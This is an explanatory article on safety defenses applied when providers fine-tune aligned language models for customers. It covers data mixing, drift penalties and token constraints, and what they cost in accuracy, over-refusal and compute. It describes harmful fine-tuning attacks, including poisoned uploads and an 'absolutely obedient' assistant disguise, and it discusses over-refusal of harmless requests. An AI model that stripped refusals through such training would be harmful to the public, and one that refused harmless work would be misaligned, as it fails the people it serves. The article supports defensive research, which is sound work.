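# What Safety Defenses Applied During Fine-Tuning Cost in Task Accuracy, Over-Refusal and Compute

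## What a fine-tuning customer can lose to a safety defense

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples, chosen to make it better at one job. Several large companies sell it as a service. The provider first aligns a model, training it to be helpful and to refuse requests for harmful content. A customer then uploads examples of its own task, such as support tickets labeled with the right department, and the provider trains the aligned model on them to produce a private version for the customer. Fine-tuning can undo part of the alignment, so that the customized model answers harmful requests the original would have refused. A fine-tuning-stage defense changes the data, loss or updates in the customer's training run to preserve the refusals, but it can also limit the improvement in task performance that the customer is paying for.

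Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell fine-tuning at the end of 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list Gemini 3.5 Flash in preview, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists the GPT-4.1 family and open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 70B, and AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's Nova models, several Llamas and Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI is winding down its self-serve platform. According to its *Deprecations* page, it stopped accepting new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from January 6, 2027.

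*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), describes a service in which the customer controls only the training data. The provider picks the training algorithm and its settings, may filter the upload, and hosts the finished model, so any harmful answer comes from the provider's own servers. In practice, customers can have more control. Microsoft lets them set the batch size, the number of passes through the data and a multiplier on the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the weights. Providers could repeat the safety training after every job. Huang and colleagues say they don't because alignment datasets are large, which makes repeating the training for each customer too expensive, and because the extra training may erase some of what the model learned from the customer's data. Every defense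 that acts during fine-tuning carries a smaller version of this second risk.

Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that training on ordinary, widely used datasets also weakens a model's refusals, though less than training on harmful data does. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that aligned models that had complied with almost no harmful requests complied with up to 85.7% of them after training on 100 harmless examples. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10% after similar training. Guo and colleagues think the model still recognizes a harmful request after such training, and that the damage is in the last layers, which turn that recognition into a refusal.

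Fine-tuning on harmless data can break a model's safety or barely affect it, depending on the set-up. Huang and colleagues describe experiments in which training an aligned Llama 2 7B only on movie-review sentiment hardly changed how often it gave harmful answers. Those runs used a small learning rate, chosen partly because it preserved the model's refusals, and LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged. Guo and colleagues also found that LoRA softens the early collapse in safety, but that it protects less as the training set grows.

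The customer also has an interest in the model refusing harmful requests. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories of harm and blocks its deployment if too many answers in any one category fail. A customer who fine-tunes without a defense can therefore end up with an accurate model that it isn't allowed to deploy.

### Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

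The customer's data are pairs of a prompt $x$ and a desired answer $y$. A language model with weights $\theta$ assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word), and the product of these probabilities over a whole answer is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the desired answers likelier, by lowering the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)],$$

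where $D$ is the customer's dataset. Each step takes a small batch of pairs, computes the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and moves the weights a little that way. The loss has no term for refusals. Any change that makes the customer's answers likelier lowers it, whatever that change does to the model's behavior on other prompts.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces the computing resources that training needs. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. Suppose $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, $B$ is 4,096 by 32 and $A$ is 32 by 4,096, so training changes only 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% as many. Microsoft uses LoRA in its fine-tuning service, and most experiments on defenses use it too. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026), for example, compares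 defenses using the same rank-32 setup for each.

### Measuring harm and learning

Two models serve as reference points below. The starting model is the aligned model before the customer fine-tunes it. The other is the model produced by undefended fine-tuning, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the customer's data with no defense.

To simulate a bad upload, researchers mix harmful examples into the data for a harmless task. The poison ratio $p$ is the harmful share of the customer's training data, so $p = 0$ means the data is clean. In their main comparison, Entesari and Fazlyab used 1,000 training examples and a poison ratio of 50%, drawing the harmful half from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers with safety labels. This is a deliberately strong attack, and a customer who collected data carelessly would presumably have a much lower ratio. Hossain, Vajpayee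 and Rambhatla (2025) tested clean data and poison ratios of 5% and 30% in *SafeTuneBed*, a toolkit for comparing defenses.

The harmful score is the share of a model's answers to harmful test prompts that a classifier judges harmful. Some papers report a similar figure called the attack success rate, but they measure it in different ways. Guo and colleagues have a language model judge each answer. Hossain and colleagues count every answer without a refusal keyword as a successful attack, even if the answer is gibberish. Comparing rates from different papers is therefore risky, even when the prompts are the same.

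Task accuracy is the fine-tuned model's score on held-out examples of the customer's own task. Three public datasets usually stand in for that task: SST-2 (classifying movie-review sentences as positive or negative), AG News (sorting news items into four topics) and GSM8K (grade-school math word problems). A model can lose safety without losing much task accuracy. In the sentiment experiments that Huang and colleagues report, the harmful score rose with the poison ratio while accuracy stayed nearly level.

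### Four families of defense, three costs

Data mixing adds safety data to the customer's training set: harmful requests with safe answers, or examples of ordinary good behavior. Drift penalties add a loss term that grows as the model moves away from the starting model. Alternating updates switch between steps on the customer's data and steps on safety data. Subspace projection removes the part of each update that points in directions the provider has linked to safety.

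All four defenses interfere with the training the customer asked for, and the most direct loss is in task accuracy. Some of the weight changes that teach the task also weaken refusals, so when a defense blocks or reverses those changes, the model learns less of the task.

The second loss is over-refusal. A model trained on many refusals may start to refuse harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. For example, it may refuse to explain how to kill a process on a computer. Task accuracy may not reflect this loss at all, since a sentiment or math test contains few such prompts. Over-refusal could matter more than a few points of accuracy to a customer in medicine or computer security, whose everyday questions sound alarming out of context.

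Finally, safety defenses take extra compute. Safety data must be processed like any other data, and some methods require extra passes through the model at every training step or preparatory work before training starts. The provider pays for this compute first and may include it in the customer's price.

### Why accuracy needs two reference points

Suppose undefended fine-tuning reaches 70% on a customer's task and a defended run reaches 64%. How much the six-point loss matters depends on the starting model's score. If it scored 40%, the defended run still gained 24 of a possible 30 points. If it scored 62%, the customer paid for a training run and gained only two of a possible eight. Comparing the defended model with the starting model alone is also misleading, because a rise from 40% to 64% can look impressive when the reader doesn't know that undefended training on the same data reaches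 70%.

Retained gain puts both reference points into one number. Writing $A$ for task accuracy,

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{A_{\text{defended}} - A_{\text{start}}}{A_{\text{undefended}} - A_{\text{start}}}.$$

If the model in the example starts at 40%, it retains $(64-40)/(70-40) = 24/30$, or 80%, of the gain. If it starts at 62%, it retains $2/8$, or 25%. Retained gain is negative if the defended model ends up worse at the task than it started, and above 100% if the defended run beats the undefended one. This measure is the reference's own. Huang and colleagues, for example, compare accuracy with and without the defense and don't include the starting model in their criterion.

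Retained gain becomes unreliable when undefended fine-tuning gains little, because the denominator is then close to zero. If the starting model scores 94% on a task and undefended fine-tuning raises that to 96%, a one-point difference between two runs of the same defense changes retained gain by 50 percentage points. If undefended fine-tuning gains nothing, the formula divides by zero. The measure is most informative on tasks that the starting model does badly and that fine-tuning improves a lot.

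The starting figure also needs checking, because the researchers may have aligned the starting model themselves. Entesari and Fazlyab, for example, first aligned each model on 5,000 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails. If this kind of alignment damages a model's math, or makes it less likely to answer in the expected format, part of the later gain from fine-tuning is recovery of something the model could already do. A high retained gain then partly reflects how easily the model can recover old skills under the defense. A customer who starts with a provider's model that has no such damage might see a different figure.

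### The conditions of Rosati and colleagues

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) proposes four conditions that a successful defense must meet. The paper mainly addresses a harder case, in which the attacker holds the weights and the defender has no control over the training, but much of its scheme also applies to a hosted service.

Resistance means that training on harmful data does not make the model harmful. Under strong resistance, harmfulness stays below a threshold set by the defender, however many steps the attacker takes. Under weak resistance, the attacker can eventually cross the threshold, but the defender tries to make that take more steps than the attacker can run. BECON, from *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), offers weak resistance because it slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it.

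Stability means the defended model does about as well as the original on harmless tasks before anyone fine-tunes it. Generalization means the defense also works against harmful examples the defender never saw, ideally of other kinds. For example, a defense built on toxic text should also work against harmful question answering.

The fourth condition, trainability, matters most to a customer. A defended model must still be able to learn harmless tasks, and about as fast as an undefended one. If $M^*$ is the defended model, $M$ the undefended one and $g$ a measure of performance on a harmless dataset $D_{\text{ok}}$, the requirement is roughly that

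$$g(M^*_{t_1}, D_{\text{ok}}) \approx g(M_{t_2}, D_{\text{ok}}) \quad \text{with} \quad |t_1 - t_2| \le \epsilon,$$

where $t_1$ and $t_2$ count training steps and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. The clause about steps makes this stricter than retained gain. A defended model that reaches full accuracy after three times as much training has a retained gain of 100% and still fails.

Rosati and colleagues call trainability optional, which is logical, since a model that can't be trained at all can't be trained to do harm. They still stress it because, they argue, people with harmless purposes would otherwise have good reason to remove the defense. A paid fine-tuning service can hardly treat trainability as optional, because customers are paying for a model that learns their task.

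Later papers by Huang and colleagues and by Hossain and colleagues name only two goals for a defense, resistance and stability. By stability they mean accuracy on the customer's task after fine-tuning, which is closer to what Rosati and colleagues called trainability. A paper that reports good stability may therefore mean either that the defense did not harm the model's general abilities or that the model could still learn.

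Rosati and colleagues also advised testing trainability on tasks that models do badly without training, so that fine-tuning can raise scores a lot. They suggested tasks such as generating structured data from text. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* measures trainability on SST-2, AG News and GSM8K instead. Such a test is less informative when the starting model has less room to improve. If the model already scores as high as it would after undefended fine-tuning, even a defense that froze every weight would pass.

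## Mixing safety examples into the customer's data

The simplest fine-tuning-stage defense leaves the training algorithm alone and changes only the data. The provider picks some safety data and sets a ratio, such as one safety example for every 100 of the customer's. It then shuffles the two sets together and runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the result. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, write this as the usual loss taken over the union of the two sets:

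$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D\,\cup\,D_{\text{safe}}}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)].$$

Nothing in this loss marks an example as the customer's or the provider's, so the ratio controls how much safety counts. If safety data makes up a share $r$ of the mixture, the average loss is $(1-r)L_{\text{task}} + rL_{\text{safe}}$. Dividing by $1-r$ gives the form that Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, use:

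$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{safe}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{r}{1-r}.$$

When safety examples make up 50% of the training data, the safety loss has the same weight as the task loss. At 10%, it has a ninth of the task loss's weight, and with one safety example per 100 task examples, it has a hundredth.

Most researchers add the safety examples to the customer's full dataset, which makes the run slightly longer. Fang and colleagues instead keep the total number of examples fixed, so they replace 10% of the customer's data with safety examples. Any loss of accuracy may come partly from training on less of the customer's data.

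### Why a small share should cost little accuracy

With one safety example per 100 and a batch size of 32, nearly three-quarters of the batches contain only the customer's data. The safety examples in the other batches should also have little effect at first, because an aligned model already gives refusals a high probability, so its loss on them is low and the updates are small. Those updates grow only if the task data starts to weaken the refusals. A math problem also looks nothing like a request for a weapon, so the model can usually learn to solve one and refuse the other without a conflict.

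Safety examples could reduce task accuracy more if the LoRA adapter is very small, because it might not have the capacity to learn both the task and the refusals. Answer format could also matter. If the customer wants a single letter and every safety example is a polite paragraph, the model may start answering the task in paragraphs. The difference in length can also make the nominal ratio misleading. With 100 one-token answers and one 60-token refusal, the refusal is about 1% of the examples but more than a third of the tokens that the model learns to produce. If the training code averages the loss over tokens, the safety data gets far more than 1% of the weight.

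### First results on general benchmarks

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) popularized the method in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, although they began with base models that had not been aligned. They took 2,000 harmful questions from Anthropic's published collection, turned them into instructions and had GPT-3.5 write safe answers. They then added 100 to 2,000 of these pairs to 20,000 general-purpose instructions and trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on the mixture. Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples were enough to reduce harmful answers substantially.

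Adding safety data barely changed accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks (BoolQ, OpenBookQA and PIQA). Every safety-trained LLaMA 7B scored within 0.6 points of the version without safety data, some higher and some lower. The adapters were very small, at rank 4, so capacity doesn't seem to have been a problem. But Bianchi and colleagues tested general abilities that the base model mostly had already. Their results show that a few hundred refusals don't damage a model, but learning a customer's specialized task in full is a harder test. When Lu and colleagues repeated the recipe on newer models with 1,000 safety examples, the side effect they found was over-refusal, at rates above 20%.

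Bianchi and colleagues also noticed that models that had learned to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") still complied fairly often with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to breaking into a house"). Refusals seem to carry over best to requests phrased like those in the safety data.

### Rewriting safety data to look like the task

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, built a defense on this sensitivity to format. They give a second language model four of the customer's examples and prompt it to rewrite each safety example in the same format and style, keeping the content of the safe answer. The fine-tuned model is then trained on refusals that match the format of the customer's data.

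They tested it on Llama 2 7B Chat with a 50% share of safety data, far above what most later work uses. The tasks were HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and PIQA (choosing the better of two ways to do a practical task). Because Eiras and colleagues report the starting model's accuracy, their figures yield retained gain:

| Task | Starting model | Undefended | Plain safety data | Rewritten safety data | Retained gain, plain | Retained gain, rewritten |
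|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 26.86% | 93.63% | 92.14% | 91.93% | 98% | 97% |
| MMLU | 44.92% | 54.99% | 53.15% | 53.12% | 82% | 81% |
| PIQA | 69.91% | 81.18% | 82.21% | 80.58% | 109% | 95% |

With rewritten data, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on HellaSwag, a small part of a 67-point gain, and by 1.9 points on MMLU, almost a fifth of a ten-point gain. The HellaSwag loss is more certain because that test has about 10,000 examples. The MMLU test has 1,530, so chance could produce a two-point difference.

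The safety benefit depended on who had prepared the data. When Eiras and colleagues used each dataset's usual format, training without a defense left attack success at 0% on one of their two harm tests, so an honest customer would have lost those two points for very little added safety. Rewriting the safety data helped against a disguised attack, in which the customer turns harmless task examples into instructions for an "absolutely obedient" assistant. On HellaSwag, this attack succeeded on 84% of harmful prompts without a defense, 63% with plain safety data and 0% with rewritten data. On PIQA, a 1% share of rewritten data usually held attack success below 5%, so a provider probably needs far less than a 50% share.

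The same experiments provide the best evidence that safety data can lower accuracy when its format differs from that of the task data. Eiras and colleagues also turned PIQA into free-form instructions with full-sentence answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on them through OpenAI's service. Accuracy was 76% without safety data, 21% with a 10% share of plain safety data, and 69% with safety data rewritten to match the task's format. PIQA has two options per question, so guessing would score 50%. A model at 21% must often be giving no answer, or answers that the scoring program can't match to either option.

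Llama 2 seems to show a milder version, falling from 76% undefended to 58% with plain safety data and 64% with rewritten data. This result is less certain because the undefended score may come from a different test set. Both defended scores are exact multiples of 1/183, which suggests a test on about a tenth of PIQA's 1,838 validation examples, but the undefended score isn't. Llama 3 8B showed no drop in the same format (60% undefended, 61% with plain data). Format clashes seem able to lower accuracy on free-form tasks, but they don't seem to do so regularly.

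### Tying refusals to a secret prompt

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, put a secret prompt of 150 random tokens before each safety example, and before every request once the model is in use. They measured its effect on task performance by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 task examples and 100 harmful ones, then scoring 200 test answers by their word overlap with reference answers. On summarizing dialogues, the starting model scored 0.26, undefended fine-tuning 0.48, plain mixing 0.47 and the secret prompt 0.46. On writing SQL database queries, the scores were 0.16, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.91. The secret prompt kept 91% of the gain from undefended fine-tuning on summaries and 95% on SQL, slightly less than plain mixing did. With no harmful examples in the customer's data, it scored 0.45 and 0.92. Both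 tasks leave the starting model plenty of room to improve, as Rosati and colleagues recommended, but the scores have only two decimals, and on summaries a difference of 0.01 changes the share of the gain kept by almost five percentage points.

### One safety example per hundred, on seven tasks

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the widest comparison of how this defense affects task performance. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 with rank-16 LoRA adapters, adding one safety example per 100 task examples. The training sets held roughly 7,000 to 10,000 task examples, so the defense added about 70 to 100 more. The tasks were grade-school math (GSM8K), competition math (MATH), HellaSwag, pronoun resolution (WinoGrande), medical exam questions (MedQA), code, and translation between English and Chinese.

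Zhang and colleagues drew the safety examples from two public collections, BeaverTails and Aegis. They compared random selection with six other ways to choose or rewrite the examples, including their own method, DataRx. The table gives the results of random selection as changes from undefended fine-tuning, in percentage points except for translation, which is in points on an automatic quality score. The last row gives attack success averaged over the seven tasks and three sets of harmful prompts.

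| | Llama 3, BeaverTails | Llama 3, Aegis | Qwen2.5, BeaverTails | Qwen2.5, Aegis | Mistral, BeaverTails | Mistral, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −0.38 | 0.00 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −4.09 | −2.20 |
| MATH | +0.28 | +0.30 | +0.68 | +0.92 | −0.10 | +0.32 |
| HellaSwag | −0.40 | −0.52 | +1.03 | +0.98 | +0.85 | +0.84 |
| WinoGrande | −1.03 | −0.55 | −0.63 | −0.87 | −0.71 | 0.00 |
| MedQA | −0.47 | +0.32 | +0.23 | −0.32 | −0.87 | −0.32 |
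| Code | −0.60 | −1.21 | +0.61 | −0.61 | +1.22 | 0.00 |
| Translation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.13 | −0.20 | +0.13 | +0.25 |
| Attack success | +38.99 | −12.74 | +31.02 | −5.29 | +9.56 | −40.98 |

Except for Mistral on GSM8K, no mixture lowered accuracy by more than two points, however Zhang and colleagues chose the safety examples. All 14 mixtures tried on that pair lowered accuracy, by 2.2 points on average. The losses ranged from 0.68 points to 4.09, the largest being a drop from 54.36% to 50.27% with random BeaverTails data. All 14 are compared with the same undefended run, and with 1,319 test problems the standard error of a single score is about 1.4 points, so a lucky reference run could explain a good part of the gap. Fang and colleagues also found losses of 0.5 to 2.1 points on a slightly newer Mistral, so some of the effect is probably real.

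The code results are too imprecise to reveal even a three-point loss in coding accuracy. Zhang and colleagues scored code on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, so each problem is worth 0.6 points. The 1.21-point loss for Llama 3 with Aegis is two problems. Across all the mixtures, the changes ranged from three fewer problems solved to five more, and a score near 57% on this test has a standard error of almost four points.

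Zhang and colleagues also don't report how accurate the models were before fine-tuning, so their results give no retained gain.

Fang and colleagues provide a useful check at a 10% share because they averaged three runs of each experiment. They tested four models on five of the same tasks (GSM8K, MATH, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and MedQA), using safety data from Aegis, BeaverTails or the model itself. Most losses were again below one point. Mistral was the exception here too, with much larger losses than before. Its WinoGrande accuracy fell from 82.35% to 73.09% with the self-generated data, 69.98% with BeaverTails and 80.77% with Aegis. Its MedQA accuracy fell by 4.2 points with the self-generated data.

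A drop of 12 points on WinoGrande is strange when the other three models lost about two points at most. One failed run in three could explain it. WinoGrande has two options per question, so guessing scores about 50%, and two runs at 82% and one at 50% average 71%. A provider that tested a 10% mixture only on Llama 3 would not have seen the drop.

### When safety data makes the model less safe

A small loss of accuracy is worth accepting only if the safety data works. Random BeaverTails examples raised Llama 3's average attack success from 20.24% to 59.23%, and Qwen2.5's from 19.06% to 50.08%. The provider would have lost almost no accuracy but ended up with a far more harmful model than one with no defense. Fang and colleagues also found that BeaverTails at a 10% share raised Llama 3's harmful score from 6.28% to 31.60%.

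Many of the answers in BeaverTails don't refuse harmful requests. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, someone asks how to slip an insect into another person's food, and the supposedly safe answer plays along with a story about a friend who enjoys eating bugs. Llama 3 and similar models already refuse many such requests, so training on answers like this one teaches them to comply. Keeping only refusals of harmful requests, balanced across types of harm, brought Llama 3 down from 59.23% to 27.89%. That removes most of the damage but is still worse than adding no safety data.

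Picking the longest answers also worked poorly, leaving Llama 3 above 50% attack success with either collection, even Aegis, where random selection worked well. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a refusal depends mostly on its first few words, so a longer answer teaches the model little more about refusing.

### Selecting the refusals a model lacks

DataRx tries to find safety examples whose answers are refusals but whose prompts the model wouldn't refuse on its own. To compute its score, Zhang and colleagues measure how much an answer resembles a refusal using the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes while processing text.

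They start with 100 harmful requests answered by refusals and 100 answered with compliance. For each request and answer together, written $d$, they record the hidden state $h^l(d)$ at the final token in every layer $l$. Averaging over each group gives a refusal center $C_r^l$ and a compliance center $C_c^l$. The refusal score of any new pair is its similarity to the first center minus its similarity to the second, averaged over all $L$ layers:

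$$R(d) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos\!\left(h^l(d), C_r^l\right) - \cos\!\left(h^l(d), C_c^l\right)\right].$$

Next, the model answers every harmful request in the safety collection itself. A candidate's selection score compares the collection's answer with the model's own:

$$\text{score}_i = R(x_i, y_i^{\text{safe}}) - R(x_i, y_i^{\text{model}}).$$

DataRx considers only refusals and keeps the highest-scoring examples. When asked how to deface Mount Rushmore, one model gave a chatty answer with a refusal score of −0.10. The collection's flat refusal scored 0.14, so the example's selection score is the difference, 0.24. When asked how to rob the Louvre, the model already refused more firmly than the collection's answer did, so that example scores −0.02. The insect example scores −0.27.

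With BeaverTails as the source, DataRx brought average attack success to 13.70% for Llama 3 and 12.29% for Qwen2.5, both lower than with undefended fine-tuning. Mistral's rate fell from 78.75% to 62.43%, still high enough to leave the model unsafe. Part of the benefit comes from comparing the collection's answer with the model's own. In a separate test with 100 selected Aegis examples, ranking by the collection's answer alone left Llama 3's attack success at 3.36%, and ranking by the difference between the two answers left it at 0.67%.

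DataRx reportedly loses as little accuracy as random selection, with Mistral on GSM8K again the only loss above two points. These figures may be unreliable, though, because for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 they are identical to the hundredth of a point on six of the seven tasks whether the safety examples came from BeaverTails or Aegis. Two different training sets are very unlikely to produce such matches, so one set of figures is probably a copying error. Zhang and colleagues also give two different averages for Llama 3's attack success with DataRx and BeaverTails, 13.70% and 17.19%, which are 6.54 and 3.05 points below the undefended 20.24%.

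Adding more safety data doesn't make up for choosing it poorly. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) examines harmless training data that teaches behavior suited to one setting but wrong in another. Training on examples from a research setting made four models behave worse in a privacy-sensitive one. Mixing in 500 to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably fix this, even when they outnumbered the task data four to one, and adding more didn't steadily improve the result. General refusals contain little about when private information may be shared, so a provider facing this problem would need safety examples about privacy.

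## Penalties that keep the model close to its starting point

Drift penalties can protect refusals without any safety data. The provider adds a weighted distance from the starting model to the task loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, d(\theta, \theta_0).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model's weights, $d$ is a measure of distance, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the penalty discourages moving away from $\theta_0$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives undefended fine-tuning, while a very large $\lambda$ holds the model at its starting point, so it keeps its refusals but doesn't learn the task. Most of these penalties don't distinguish changes that weaken refusals from changes that teach the task, so how much they interfere with learning the task depends on how far the model has to move to learn it and on how the provider measures distance.

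### Distance between weights, activations or outputs

The simplest distance is the squared difference between the two sets of weights, $\|\theta - \theta_0\|_2^2$. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) tested it on image classifiers and recommended it as the standard baseline for fine-tuning. Among defenses for language models, Lisa uses a similar term while alternating between customer data and safety data, and AsFT penalizes movement only in chosen directions.

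Weights are an indirect measure of behavior, because two models with very different weights can produce nearly the same outputs. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, therefore measured distance between activations, another name for a model's hidden states. Their penalty, LDIFS, is

$$d(\theta, \theta_0) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\|\Phi_\theta(x_i) - \Phi_{\theta_0}(x_i)\right\|_2^2,$$

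where $\Phi_\theta(x_i)$ strings together the activations from several layers for training example $x_i$. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on ten image-classification tasks. Compared with the same training without a penalty, the weight penalty lowered accuracy on the new task by 1.1 points on average, and by 4.2 points on the worst task, recognizing textures. LDIFS left average accuracy unchanged and preserved more of what the model knew about other images.

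For language models the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between outputs. At each position in an answer, both models give every possible next token a probability, and the divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_v p_0(v) \log \frac{p_0(v)}{p_\theta(v)}.$$

With LoRA, the provider doesn't have to store a second model, because switching off the added matrices gives back the starting model. But each batch needs an extra pass.

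The provider also has to decide which prompts to use when comparing the fine-tuned model with the starting model. Most methods use the customer's own data. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) computes the divergence on safety data instead, so the penalty doesn't directly resist changes in how the model answers the customer's prompts. The provider then needs safety data again, but the model learns from the starting model's full probabilities rather than only from one written refusal.

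### A one-variable example

Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and the task loss is $\frac{1}{2}h(\theta - m)^2$. The best value for the task is $m$, and $h$ is the curvature, which says how sharply the loss rises on either side of it. Add a penalty of $\frac{1}{2}\lambda\theta^2$. The total is lowest where $h(\theta - m) + \lambda\theta = 0$, which gives

$$\theta = \frac{h}{h+\lambda}\,m, \qquad \frac{\text{remaining task loss}}{\text{initial task loss}} = \left(\frac{\lambda}{h+\lambda}\right)^2.$$

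If the penalty is as strong as the curvature ($\lambda = h$), the model moves halfway to the optimum and a quarter of the initial loss remains. If the penalty is a tenth as strong, the model moves 91% of the way and less than 1% of the loss remains.

The penalty leaves the same fraction of the initial loss on every task, but the amount left grows with the square of the distance $m$. With $h = \lambda = 1$, a task at $m = 2$ starts with a loss of 2 and ends at 0.5, while a task at $m = 10$ starts at 50 and ends at 12.5. If the model needs a loss below 1 to answer correctly, it learns the first task and fails the second. Accuracy often has a threshold like this, because the score doesn't change until the right token becomes more likely than the wrong one. The penalty therefore reduces accuracy most on tasks far from the model's starting behavior.

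A similar calculation works for the KL penalty. If the model could fit any probabilities it liked, the ones that minimize the task loss plus $\lambda D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \| p_\theta)$ would be a weighted average of the customer's data and the starting model:

$$p_\theta(v) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(v) + \lambda\, p_0(v)}{1+\lambda}.$$

If the customer's answer is "8" and the starting model gives nearly all its probability to "6", the two tokens end up equally likely at $\lambda = 1$, and the customer's token gets 91% at $\lambda = 0.1$. Some methods swap $p_0$ and $p_\theta$ in the divergence, which penalizes the model more for using tokens that the starting model gave almost no probability. With this change, the "8" still gets most of the probability at $\lambda = 0.1$ as long as the starting model gave it more than about two chances in a billion.

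### Holding only the first few tokens

An aligned model usually refuses in its first few words, and fine-tuning on harmful data changes the probabilities of those words most. Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, built a loss that holds the start of the answer tightly and the rest loosely:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)\right],$$

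where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint at position $t$. The gradient is easier to read than the loss. It equals the ordinary fine-tuning gradient at each token multiplied by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\beta_t}},$$

where $r_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the starting model. At the start of training $r_t = 1$ and $w_t = 1$, so nothing is different from undefended fine-tuning. Once a token has become ten times likelier, its updates shrink to 2% of their normal size with $\beta_t = 2$, but only to 89% with $\beta_t = 0.1$. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for everything after.

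With 100 harmful training examples, this penalty cut attack success from 88.9% to 4.6% on Llama 2 7B Chat and from 81.6% to 1.9% on Gemma 1.1 7B. The researchers also fine-tuned both models on three harmless tasks and averaged the results over three runs. Summaries and SQL are again scored by word overlap, and math by accuracy.

| Model and task | Starting model | Undefended | Constrained | Retained gain |
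|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, summaries | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 | 94% |
| Llama 2, SQL | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 99% |
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 | 73% |
| Gemma, summaries | 36.0 | 51.5 | 51.9 | 103% |
| Gemma, SQL | 88.0 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 95% |
| Gemma, GSM8K | 28.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 | 101% |

Llama 2 lost more than a quarter of its math gain, and Gemma lost none. Part of the Llama 2 loss seems to come from the loose constraint on later tokens, because a $\beta$ of 0.1 at every position already lowered its math score to 39.4%.

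Setting $\beta$ to 2 at every position kept the model very safe but badly hurt task performance. Summaries fell to 42.5, SQL to 92.6, and math accuracy to 2.1%. A penalty that only prevented learning would have left math at 25.5%, so this one must have damaged either the model's arithmetic or the form of its answers.

The constrained runs also differed from the undefended ones in using warmup, which raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. When Qi and colleagues added the same warmup to undefended training, attack success after training on summaries fell from 23.4% to 3.8%, compared with 3.2% for the constrained run, and Llama 2 kept its full math score (41.6%). Warmup alone therefore gave an honest customer nearly all the protection without lowering accuracy, but it did nothing against the 100 harmful examples, where attack success stayed at 89.4%.

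All three tasks have fairly long answers, but a sentiment classifier's whole answer fits within the first five tokens, where the constraint is tightest. The model could therefore be slow to learn labels that it rarely produced before fine-tuning.

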